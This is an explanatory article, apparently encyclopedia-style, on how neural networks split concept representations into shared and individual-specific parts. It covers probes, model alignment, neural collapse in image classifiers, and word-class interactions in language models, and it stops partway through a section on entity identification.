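# Shared and individual-specific concept representations in learned models

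## What shared and individual-specific mean for a learned representation

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a trained model computes for an input on the way to its output. An image classifier computes one such list from a photograph of a dog at each layer, and the last layer turns the final list into a label such as "dog". Because the model has to give photographs of different dogs the same label, it computes similar lists for them, though the lists are seldom identical. Each list therefore has a part common to dogs in general and a part specific to the particular dog.

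To interpret a claim that something is "shared", readers need to know whether the individuals being compared are instances, models or people. A concept here is a category or property that groups many instances, and an instance is a single member of it, such as one photograph, one word or one dog called Rex. The individuals can also be trained models. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, end up with different numbers for the same picture of Rex, and the shared part is whatever all the models have in common. When the individuals are people, a breeder and someone who fears dogs may group animals differently. Researchers can estimate a vector for each person's concept of a dog from that person's judgements about which animals resemble each other.

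### Vectors and directions

The list of numbers is a vector, and each number is the activation of one neuron, the basic computing unit of the network. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a set of representations as a matrix with one row for each instance and one column for each neuron. For 1,000 photographs and a layer of 512 neurons, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 512 columns.

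Most work on concepts looks at whole rows rather than single columns. Bau (2024) points out in his course notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, that each layer in a simple feedforward network is a bottleneck whose vector fully determines everything the later layers compute. Some neurons respond to one recognisable concept, but many do not. On the view Bau describes as distributed representation, every neuron helps encode many concepts at once. A concept may then correspond to a direction in the space of all the neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if it is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. A brown dog on grass, for example, would be represented as a weighted sum of a dog direction, a brown direction and a grass direction. They treat linear representation as a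 hypothesis with good empirical support.

### The shared part and the remainder

The basic decomposition is a single line:

individual = shared part + individual remainder

Suppose a very small model represents each photograph by three numbers, and the table below shows the numbers for four dogs. Their average is (5, 2, 2). If we treat that average as the shared part, subtracting it from each dog's numbers gives that dog's remainder.

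| Dog | Representation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Rex | (5, 2, 1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Bella | (4, 2, 3) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Max | (6, 1, 2) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Luna | (5, 3, 2) | (0, 1, 0) |

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are, is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Rex and Bella have a cosine similarity of 0.92, mostly because of the large part they share. Their remainders have a cosine similarity of −0.71, which shows that the two differ from the typical dog in largely opposite ways.

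An average is only one way to estimate the shared part. It minimizes the sum of the squared remainders, but it depends on which instances went into it. It also mixes what dogs share with each other and what they share with everything else. If all animals in the collection averaged (2, 2, 2), then only (3, 0, 0) of the dog average would be particular to dogs. If a concept has two separate clusters, such as puppies and adult dogs, the average can fall between them and resemble no dog. A typical member or a common direction may work better in such a case. A codebook (a fixed list of vectors that allows many shared parts instead of one) or a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary) may also work better.

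### Why the split saves space

Splitting data in this way also shortens its description. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* starts from the observation that any regularity in data can be used to compress it. A 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001 can be compressed to a one-line program, while the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly cannot be compressed at all. The simplest formal version is the two-part code, which chooses the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe H and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D with the help of H. The second part has to record only the errors that the hypothesis makes.

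A plain list of 1,000 items with 100 yes/no attributes each takes 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 bits. If every item differs from a common prototype in exactly 3 attributes, we can instead store the prototype once, in 100 bits, and record which 3 attributes differ for each item. There are 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 ways to choose 3 attributes out of 100, so identifying one choice takes log2 of 161,700, or about 17.3 bits. The total is 100 + 1,000 × 17.3, or roughly 17,400 bits, less than a fifth of the plain list. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the same count in general form, adding the length of the model to the logarithm of the number of ways to choose d elements out of m.

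The prototype takes up only 100 of those 17,400 bits, so more than 99 per cent of the compressed file describes individuals. Discarding the exceptions would leave a 100-bit file that gets 97 of every 100 attributes right but can't distinguish any item from any other. The saving also depends on the items having something in common. If coin tosses had set the attributes, a typical item would differ from any prototype in about 50 of 100 places. Naming those places takes about 96 bits, and stating the number of exceptions uses up the roughly 4 bits saved over listing all 100 attributes directly.

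The figure of 17,400 assumes that sender and receiver have already agreed on the format, including the number 3. Grünwald regards this as the weak point of the two-part code, since the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds that the two-part code is generally not the shortest of its kind. It also notes that models made of real numbers, such as neural networks, can be encoded only after choosing a precision, and that this choice changes the balance between the two parts.

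### What a probe can read

A short description may exist without a trained network using it, so researchers need to test what a representation contains. They usually do this with a linear probe. They freeze the model, collect its vectors for many labelled inputs, and train a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible label. The shared part is readable if the classifier can tell dogs from cats in photographs it was not trained on, and some of the individual-specific remainder is readable if it can tell Rex from other dogs.

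A probe also learns, though, so it may succeed because of its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task that uses random labels. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the vectors of the language model ELMo. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The equivalent for dogs would be to randomly label Rex A and Bella B in all their photographs. No general rule connects such labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each individual and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0.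 A probe with an added hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about the representation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the same probes ran on a model with random weights, which should not happen if the control measured only the probe. The control also measures how easily each word's identity, the individual remainder, can be read from the representation. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers fits this. Part of speech was slightly more readable from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was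 higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggest that the first layer gives easier access to word identity.

Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one of these networks with 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.4 per cent for the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of that information came from pretrained word vectors, as accuracy for this design was only about 60 per cent with random vectors.

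The direct test is to remove the information and watch what the model does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a probe, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another on what was left, and went on until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's word prediction from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7. The starts of phrases were readable too, at 85 per cent, yet removing them left word prediction at 94.2, no worse than before. (When the word to predict was hidden, as in BERT's training, the loss was 0.8 points.)

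*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). A probe that reads the first number fails when that number is deleted, but a new probe can read y from the second. In Jiang's experiments on small sequence models, a refitted probe regained its accuracy in every case he checked, so deleting a single direction does not test whether the model uses the information. Removing all the linearly readable directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, compared with under 3 per cent for random directions. All of these tests miss information stored in a form that no linear probe can read.

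A model can encode the correct answer to a letter-counting question and still answer wrongly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters count the occurrences of a letter in a word, with 1, 2 and 3 equally common as correct answers. The models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Linear probes at the last piece of the word recovered the correct count with over 80 per cent accuracy at most layers, including for words that the model then got wrong. Some of the information faded before reaching the position where the model produces its answer, and the final layers lowered the probability of the right number. In a different task, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found the correct answer readable at the final layer in 74 per cent of the trials that the model had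 answered wrongly.

### When two models have the same concept

Representations are harder to compare between models than within one model because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons, along with the weights before and after them, leaves the outputs unchanged. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If a second network is a copy of the small dog model with its first and third neurons swapped, Rex becomes (1, 2, 5). The cosine similarity between the two vectors for Rex is then 0.47, although the networks compute the same function and the similarity between Rex and Bella is still 0.92 within each network.

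Some layers allow even more freedom. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word vectors, where applying an invertible linear map to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow can change every coordinate while leaving the model's output the same. In a transformer, the network type behind most language models, a running vector called the residual stream passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. To align two independently trained transformers, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) fits one rotation (or reflection) for the whole residual stream and separate reorderings for the neurons and attention heads of each layer. Without such an alignment, what remains after subtracting one model's vector from another's may reflect only a different choice of axes.

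The claim that two models share a concept can therefore be stronger or weaker. The strongest version is that the same neuron exists in both. To test this, researchers pair each neuron in the first model with the neuron in the second whose activations on the same inputs correlate with it most closely, then check how high the correlations are. Models that fail this test may still match in a weaker sense. Within a single network, too, structure that doesn't show up in single neurons can appear in combinations of them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separate machinery behind two unrelated tasks in one type of small recurrent network. They scored how selectively a deletion disabled one task and spared the other. The score was 0.00 when they sorted single neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a more general linear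 map.

A weaker claim is that the concept has the same direction after a linear map aligns the two spaces. The strict version permits only rotations and reflections, which preserve distances and angles. One finds the rotation or reflection that brings the two matrices as close together as possible, then computes the cosine similarity between Rex's aligned vector from one model and his vector from the other. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) extends the idea to many models by aligning them all to a common centre, which serves as the average and lets the models be compared on each photograph.

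Researchers disagree about whether to treat two representations as equivalent whenever an invertible linear map relates them. Klabunde and colleagues report the argument in favour, which is that a following linear layer could undo any such map. They also report the objection that when there are more neurons than instances, all full-rank representations count as equivalent, so a match is uninformative. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) adds that, with the usual random starting weights, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of training runs, but applying an arbitrary linear map does. Studies that allow any invertible linear map should at least fit it on some instances and test it on others.

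The remaining kind of match ignores coordinates and compares neighbours. It counts how many of the k dogs nearest to Rex in one model are also among his k nearest in the other. This works even when the models have different numbers of neurons. Rotations never change the count, but more general linear maps can. In the table above, Rex's nearest neighbour is Luna, but it becomes Bella if every dog's middle number is multiplied by 3, a linear change that can be undone without loss.

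## Image classifiers that pull each category towards a single point

The differences between Rex and Bella don't help an image classifier that has to label both of them "dog". Late in training, the last-layer vectors of training images with the same label often move towards their common average, so each vector's difference from that average shrinks towards zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this process neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020).

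### Training past zero error

A classifier assigns a probability to every label and picks the highest. Its training error is the share of training images it gets wrong. Training minimises a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label. A dog photograph that gets 90 per cent for "dog" counts as correct but still has a loss of 0.105, which falls to 0.010 at 99 per cent. Training can therefore keep changing the network after it classifies every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues call this stage the terminal phase of training, and studied it in three network designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, from handwritten digits to the photographs of ImageNet. They trained 480 networks, including those used to choose learning rates, each for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training images).

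Their measurements split the variation among images into two parts. Let h be the last-layer vector of one image, μ_c the mean of its class and μ_G the mean of all images. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all images, and describes how individual images differ from their class mean. The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over all classes, and describes how far apart the class means lie, which are the parts that images of the same class share. If the classes are equally large, Σ_W and Σ_B add up to the total covariance.

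The four dogs of the previous section have remainders with squared lengths 1, 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.5. Suppose that four cats scatter equally widely around a mean of (2, 2, 5). The midpoint between the two class means is (3.5, 2, 3.5), and the squared distance from each mean to the midpoint is 4.5. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is then 1.5/4.5, or 1/3. If every remainder shrinks to a tenth of its length, the ratio drops to 1/300. Papyan and colleagues tracked a refined version of this ratio, which rescales each direction by the between-class variance along it.

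They describe four changes, which the literature labels NC1 to NC4:

- NC1, variability collapse: the within-class covariance shrinks to zero, so every training image lands on its class mean.
- NC2: the class means, measured from the global mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- NC3: the last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- NC4: the classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the image's vector.

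Papyan and colleagues prove that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the last layer is optimal for the vectors it receives. Once the weight vectors are proportional to the centred means, the classifier picks the class whose centred mean has the largest dot product with the image's vector. Since all the centred means have the same length, that mean is also the nearest to the image's vector.

A short calculation gives the angles in NC2. The centred means of K equally large classes sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. If each has length r and each pair forms the same angle θ, expanding that square gives

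K r² + K(K − 1) r² cos θ = 0, and hence cos θ = −1/(K − 1).

Under full collapse, two classes point in opposite directions, three sit 120 degrees apart in a plane, and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron, 109.5 degrees apart. With ten classes the angle is 96.4 degrees, and with a thousand it is 90.06, almost a right angle. Dogs are then as far from cats as from lorries, so full collapse removes what categories have in common as well as the differences among members of each category.

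Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that, by the same algebra, centring alone forces the average cosine between equal-length vectors to −1/(K − 1), whether or not they come from a trained network. Only the spread of the cosines around that average can therefore give evidence of collapse. Papyan and colleagues measured this spread and found that it fell towards zero.

Test accuracy rose between the first epoch with no training errors and the final epoch in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the median gain across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell for two of the three networks, including DenseNet, which dropped from 65.04 to 62.38 per cent. Collapse and accuracy mostly increased together, but the comparison can't separate the effect of collapse from that of longer training.

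### Subcategories inside a collapsed class

Vectors within a class can still have structure when their variance is close to zero. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five largely unrelated pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. A ResNet-18 trained on the five merged labels received no signal separating airplanes from dogs, and its vectors collapsed into five clusters in the expected arrangement.

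Yang and colleagues then calculated the average squared distance between images of every pair of original classes. If the collapse were exact, an airplane would be as close to a dog, the class it was merged with, as to another airplane. At the end of training, however, images of the same original class were still closer to each other than to images of the class they were merged with.

To find out how much information this small difference held, they tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels. Within each merged class, they reduced the vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours close, and clustered them into two groups. They then used these groups as labels to train a linear probe on the original vectors. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the probe identified the original class with over 93 per cent accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on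 all ten labels. If the collapse had been exact, even a classifier that always identified the merged class would have had to guess between its two original classes, and would have scored about 50 per cent.

Yang and colleagues gave the procedure some outside help by setting the algorithm to find two groups and choosing the matching between groups and class names that scored best. Neither step could produce 93 per cent from vectors without structure. The test recovers only one binary distinction per image, so it shows that subcategories survive, but not whether anything specific to an individual dog does.

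Further runs show what the surviving structure depends on:

- After 1,000 epochs the two groups were still visible.
- On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues trained with the official 20 superclasses, each made of five similar classes. Bicycles and motorcycles now blended together, though both stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When they formed the 20 superclasses at random, the original classes separated much better.
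- They also split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. The vectors first formed ten clusters and later moved towards 20, while keeping traces of the ten.
- The merged-label effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

As in Hewitt and Liang's control task, the network can fit the random split only by memorising individual images. Last-layer vectors can therefore carry information about individual images when fitting the labels requires it. A later section covers memorisation in language models.

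Yang and colleagues also prove a result for a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs come from four clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other, and each of the two labels covers two clusters. After a stated number of training steps, two inputs from one cluster are far closer in the hidden layer than two inputs from different clusters with the same label, because the neurons align more with the cluster centres than with the noise in single inputs. The theorem illustrates a mechanism but does not cover the CIFAR-10 experiment, because it requires the cube root of the input dimension to be much larger than the number of training examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, with a cube root of about 15, and the training set has 50,000 images.

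### Why idealised models collapse completely

Most proofs of exact collapse use the unconstrained features model. It drops the image and the layers that process it, and treats the last-layer vector of each training example as a set of numbers that the optimiser can choose freely. For one dog photograph with vector h, the quantity to minimise is

loss(Wh, "dog") + (λ/2)‖h‖²,

where W is the weight matrix of the last layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty on long vectors. Every dog photograph poses exactly this problem, because the pixels appear nowhere in it. For a fixed W the cross-entropy is convex in h and the penalty is strictly convex, so there is only one best vector and all dogs receive it. That is NC1. The proofs that Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, reviews extend the result to the arrangement of the class means. The model can't show whether subcategories survive,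 Yang and colleagues object, because it removes the input from the start.

A real network uses one set of weights to turn thousands of different photographs into vectors, and weight decay usually acts on those weights instead of directly on the vectors. Training also stops after a finite time. In Rupa's experiments with a small network, training accuracy reached 100 per cent by epoch 10, but the variance ratio was still above 0.076 after 600 epochs with cross-entropy alone. Rupa got the ratio below 0.01 only by switching to squared error after 200 epochs. With some activation functions, the ratio stayed between 0.03 and 0.08 even after the switch, and very strong weight decay prevented collapse.

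Harder image collections leave more variation within each class. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that Papyan and colleagues measured a within-class to between-class ratio of around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for ImageNet, where they used 600 images per class. They also left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly cropped or altered copies, which adds variation within each class. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within a standard training run on any of four benchmarks, two with a ResNet-50 and two with BERT. Near-total collapse is thus a property of long training on fairly easy, unaltered data, and many networks in practical use never reach it.

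### When the remainder shrinks

Fitting the labels and shrinking the within-class variance can take very different amounts of time. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, derived the number of training steps sufficient for each in a simplified class of networks trained with squared error. The number is proportional to 1/η for fitting the training set and to 1/(λη) for the within-class variance to vanish, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Halving the weight decay therefore doubles only the second number.

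They link the delay to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only does well on new data much later. They induced grokking in a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits by making its starting weights eight times larger. Within-class variance fell when test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted the training images, and both changes came sooner with stronger weight decay. This is consistent with their explanation that tighter clusters are easier to separate. The shared timing alone doesn't establish that explanation, since weight decay could drive both changes.

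Rupa found that the average length of the last-layer vectors marks the moment of collapse. For a given network design and image collection, the length at which collapse occurred varied by less than 8 per cent across different depths, widths and weight decays. When Rupa rescaled the vectors to 0.3 or 3 times their length, further training brought them back to the same value. Rupa does not regard the length as an early warning, however, because it changes together with the collapse. The networks were small, and the images came from three simple collections.

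The subcategories that Yang and colleagues found may also be temporary. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on 800 artificial sequences with eight labels such as "red circle" and "red square". Nothing in the labels indicated that these two share a colour, but early in training the vectors still grouped by shared colour and shape. Given enough capacity and time, the grouping faded and the eight labels moved towards being equally far apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that the structure in image classifiers is also temporary. Their longest runs lasted 10,000 epochs, ten times as many as those of Yang and colleagues, though on 800 examples instead of 50,000. It is not known whether an image classifier would lose its subcategories after 10,000 epochs.

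### Unseen images and new categories

Collapse on training images does not always carry over to new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet-18 collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training set but not on the test set. Larger training sets made the test vectors cluster more tightly and the training vectors less tightly. They argue that full collapse to the correct point on test data is implausible, because the best possible classifier could then be extracted from a network trained on only ten images.

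Hui and colleagues report that more collapse gave worse features for transfer, which means reusing a trained network's vectors for a different task. This fits the merged-label experiment. A user who later needs to tell airplanes from dogs depends entirely on the variation that collapse removes.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had reached a more favourable conclusion. They measured collapse for two classes as the sum of their variances divided by twice the squared distance between their means, which gives 3/36, or 0.083, for the dogs and cats above. They trained networks on 5 to 60 classes and tested them on new ones. As the number of training classes grew, the new classes formed tighter clusters, and a simple classifier trained on five examples of each became more accurate. With five new classes from Mini-ImageNet, their basic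 version was 72.0 per cent accurate, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

They also prove that low values of this measure guarantee few errors. For five classes with five examples each, their general bound on the error rate is 76.8 times the measure, so it is informative only when the measure is below 0.013. They obtain much tighter bounds by assuming that the vectors of each class follow a normal distribution.

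The disagreement is partly about definitions. Galanti and colleagues count a falling ratio as collapse, whereas Hui and colleagues require the ratio to approach zero as training continues on a fixed number of images. In most datasets, the unseen classes were still much more spread out than the training classes. The networks trained on more classes also collapsed less on those classes but did better on new ones. Both sets of results therefore fit the view that learning many distinctions improves transfer, and that removing the remaining variation within classes does not help by itself.

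### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, whose label is the next token (a word or piece of a word). It differs from an image classifier in that the same text can continue in several ways, so training error never reaches zero. Hui and colleagues add that developers often train language models for less than one full pass through the data, which is too little to fit every example.

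Abrahao measured 14 open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and split the variance of their vectors at the layer before the last. In 13 of the models, differences between contexts that precede the same token accounted for 79 to 91 per cent of the variance, and broad categories of tokens accounted for only 4 to 12 per cent. The rest came from differences between tokens within a category, which the next section examines word by word. In the exception, GPT-2 XL, context accounted for 69 per cent and categories for 28 per cent. Model size made no consistent difference, which is evidence against the idea that larger models come closer to collapse.

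Abrahao argues that the models need this variation. If the preceding text helps to decide between "dog" and "puppy", the vectors before the two words can't all be the same. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves that the spread must be at least proportional to the information that context gives about the choice; for larger categories this is still a conjecture. As the Pythia models trained, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps and fell to 5 to 7 per cent by mid-training. It then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes, while the models' predictions kept improving.

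## Words and named individuals in language models

The word "walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk home". A language model computes a different vector for it in each phrase, and part of the difference should be the same for all words that can be either a noun or a verb. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of a word's vector comes from the word itself, how much from its grammatical class, and how much is specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb.

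Linguists disagree about whether people store words and phrases that they could work out from the parts. On one view, speakers memorise only what they cannot work out this way, so they do not store regular forms separately. In usage-based theories, speakers also store frequent words and phrases whole, even when they are fully predictable.

### Splitting a word's vector

For each word and class, Houghton and colleagues average the word's vectors over all the sentences in which it belongs to that class. They write the average for word i in class c as

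M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c).

Here μ is the mean of all these averages. The item component α(i) is the word's mean across its classes, minus μ. The class component β(c) is the mean of all words in that class, minus μ. The interaction γ(i,c) is what remains. All uses of "walk" share α(walk), all verbs share β(verb), and only "walk" as a verb has γ(walk, verb).

Suppose that a small model represents two words by three numbers each:

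| | Noun | Verb | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (6, 5, 3) | (6, 1, 1) | (6, 3, 2) |
| run | (2, 3, 1) | (2, 3, 3) | (2, 3, 2) |
| Mean | (4, 4, 2) | (4, 2, 2) | (4, 3, 2) |

Then μ is (4, 3, 2), α(walk) is (2, 0, 0) and β(verb) is (0, −1, 0). These add up to (6, 2, 2), but the vector for "walk" as a verb is (6, 1, 1), so the interaction is (0, −1, −1). In each of the four cells, the squared length is 4 for the item component, 1 for the class component and 2 for the interaction, or 57, 14 and 29 per cent of the total of 7.

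Averages over real sentences are noisy. If a word occurs only ten times as a noun, its average depends on which ten sentences the collection contains. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the other terms, so it includes this noise. Its size is calculated from squared values, so the noise always makes the interaction look larger.

To remove the noise, Houghton and colleagues divide the occurrences at random into two halves, estimate each component separately in both, and take the dot product of the two estimates. If g is the true interaction and e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two halves, the product is

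(g + e₁)·(g + e₂) = |g|² + g·e₁ + g·e₂ + e₁·e₂.

The errors are independent and average to zero, so the last three terms also average to zero, leaving the squared length of g. If there is no interaction and the halves happen to give (1, −1) and (1, 1), each estimate has a squared length of 2, but their dot product is 0. Houghton and colleagues repeat the split 200 times and count a component as present if the 95 per cent interval excludes zero. They tested the method on made-up vectors with known components. It measured a planted interaction of 10 per cent almost exactly, and when there was no interaction, it falsely detected one in about 5 per cent of runs, the expected rate. This held even when the contexts varied fifty times as much as the words and classes.

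### An interaction without anything to learn

An interaction between word and class in a trained model might reflect something peculiar about how people use "walk" as a verb, or it might come from the network itself. Houghton and colleagues separated these possibilities with artificial languages of 60 words and four classes. Each word appeared 24 times in each class, each time in a different context. The experimenters set how strongly the word, the class, their interaction and the context affected the probabilities of the next token. In some languages they set the interaction to zero, so that the effects of word and class were additive.

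They trained small networks with one hidden layer on these languages, in 37,800 runs. Some of the networks used ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In languages without an interaction, 45 per cent of the runs with ReLU still showed one, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. The interaction was small, with a median of 0.56 per cent of the three components at the widest layer. Linear networks cannot form an interaction from such input, because a linear map of a sum is the sum of the mapped parts.

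ReLU can create an interaction between word and class even when their contributions to a neuron's input only add. If the word and the class each contribute +1 or −1, the four possible sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, which ReLU turns into 2, 0, 0 and 0. The mean output is 0.5, and a +1 from either the word or the class raises the average by 0.5. Adding these effects to the mean predicts an output of 1.5 when both contributions are +1, but the neuron outputs 2. The remaining 0.5 is the interaction.

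Models can therefore hold combination-specific information about perfectly regular forms, as people do according to usage-based theories. In those theories the information depends on how often a form occurs, whereas in this experiment the interaction follows from the network's arithmetic. The interaction took up a larger share of wider ReLU hidden layers, while narrow ones represented the word, class and interaction components in overlapping directions.

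### Six pretrained models

To study real language, Houghton and colleagues used about 706,000 words of English text with grammatical labels. They selected 78 words that occur at least ten times each as a noun and as a verb, and 49 nouns that occur at least ten times each as a subject and as an object. They compared three Pythia models with three OPT-BabyLM models of similar size. The Pythia models have 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens of varied text. The OPT-BabyLM models were trained on about 3 billion tokens of the kind of text available to children.

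The table gives the range across the six models at the deepest layer, leaving aside variation between contexts. (The prose of the paper gives the two class ranges in the opposite order; the table follows its detailed results.)

| Component | Part of speech | Grammatical role |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

For part of speech, the interaction is larger than the class component in every model, so a word's change from noun to verb is more specific to that word than its change from subject to object. This interaction is about twice as large in the Pythia models as in the BabyLM models. The Pythia models were trained on a hundred times as much text, but the two families also differ in design and in the kind of text used, so the cause is unclear.

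When Houghton and colleagues included differences between the contexts in which a word appeared, these accounted for 56 to 72 per cent of the variation among individual tokens. The word itself accounted for 19 to 38 per cent, the class for 1 to 3 per cent and the interaction for 2 to 8 per cent.

The interaction made up less than 1 per cent of the three components in every model at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined a word with its neighbours. It grew towards the final layer, as did the class component. Nouns and verbs tend to follow different words, so the interaction could just reflect the preceding context. To test this, Houghton and colleagues used only words outside their selection to fit a linear map that predicts a token's vector from the preceding token's vector. The map accounted for 8 to 21 per cent of the interaction at the deepest layer, and a nonlinear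 version accounted for little more.

The item and class components were almost at right angles, and removing the class direction left more than 99 per cent of the item component intact. The interaction was less separate from them. The directions of the item and class components contained 11 to 24 per cent of its squared length for part of speech and 7 to 18 per cent for grammatical role, compared with at most 6 per cent for random directions. In the small example above, the figure is 50 per cent because the interaction (0, −1, −1) shares its second coordinate with the class component. Because of this overlap, deleting the shared directions from a model's vectors would damage some of the information specific to single combinations.

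Houghton and colleagues also tested whether a probe can read the class from the interaction. They removed the shared class direction from every token's vector, then trained a separate linear probe for each word to distinguish, for example, noun uses of "walk" from verb uses. Accuracy was 94 per cent for part of speech and 84 per cent for grammatical role in the largest Pythia model, and 90 and 80 per cent for BabyLM. With shuffled labels, it was about 50 per cent. The vector for "walk" as a verb therefore carries a signal specific to that word as well as the one shared by all verbs, but the probes do not show whether the model uses the word-specific signal.

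### What a class share of 1 to 3 per cent means

The low class share means that replacing every token's vector with the average for its class would remove only 1 to 3 per cent of the squared error, so two verbs chosen at random are hardly closer together than a verb and a noun. Abrahao's low shares for token categories, reported in the previous section, are consistent with this, though Abrahao grouped vectors by the next token.

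The class component can account for a small share of the variation and still let a linear probe identify the class, because the probe needs only one direction. With only two classes, the component lies along a single direction, out of 2,048 in the largest models. In Pythia 1.4B, that direction accounts for 2.4 per cent of the variation for part of speech, compared with about 0.05 per cent for an average direction.

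A component's share of the variance also does not determine how much it affects the output. Houghton and colleagues repeated the measurement after applying the last matrix, which turns a vector into scores for every possible next token. For part of speech, the class component's share of the total for the three components rose from 5–10 per cent to 12–15 per cent. For grammatical role, it changed little in most models.

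The calculation included only words that occur in both classes. Averaging could not separate what a word like "dog", which is nearly always a noun, shares with other nouns from what is specific to it. The item component is not purely individual either, since it includes whatever "walk" shares with words of similar meaning, such as "stroll". All six models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the text is entirely English.

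### One name for several individuals, several names for one

Unlike "walk", a name can refer to different individuals. "Georgia" can be a country or a US state, and a model has to distinguish the two. It also has to link different names for the same individual. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested both abilities in GPT-2, three Llama models and Mistral 7B.

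Sakata and colleagues used sentences in which each name is labelled with the person, place or organisation it refers to. Because these models process text from left to right, the vector for a name at the start of a sentence can't reflect the words that follow. They therefore entered every sentence twice in a row and took the vector for the name's second occurrence.

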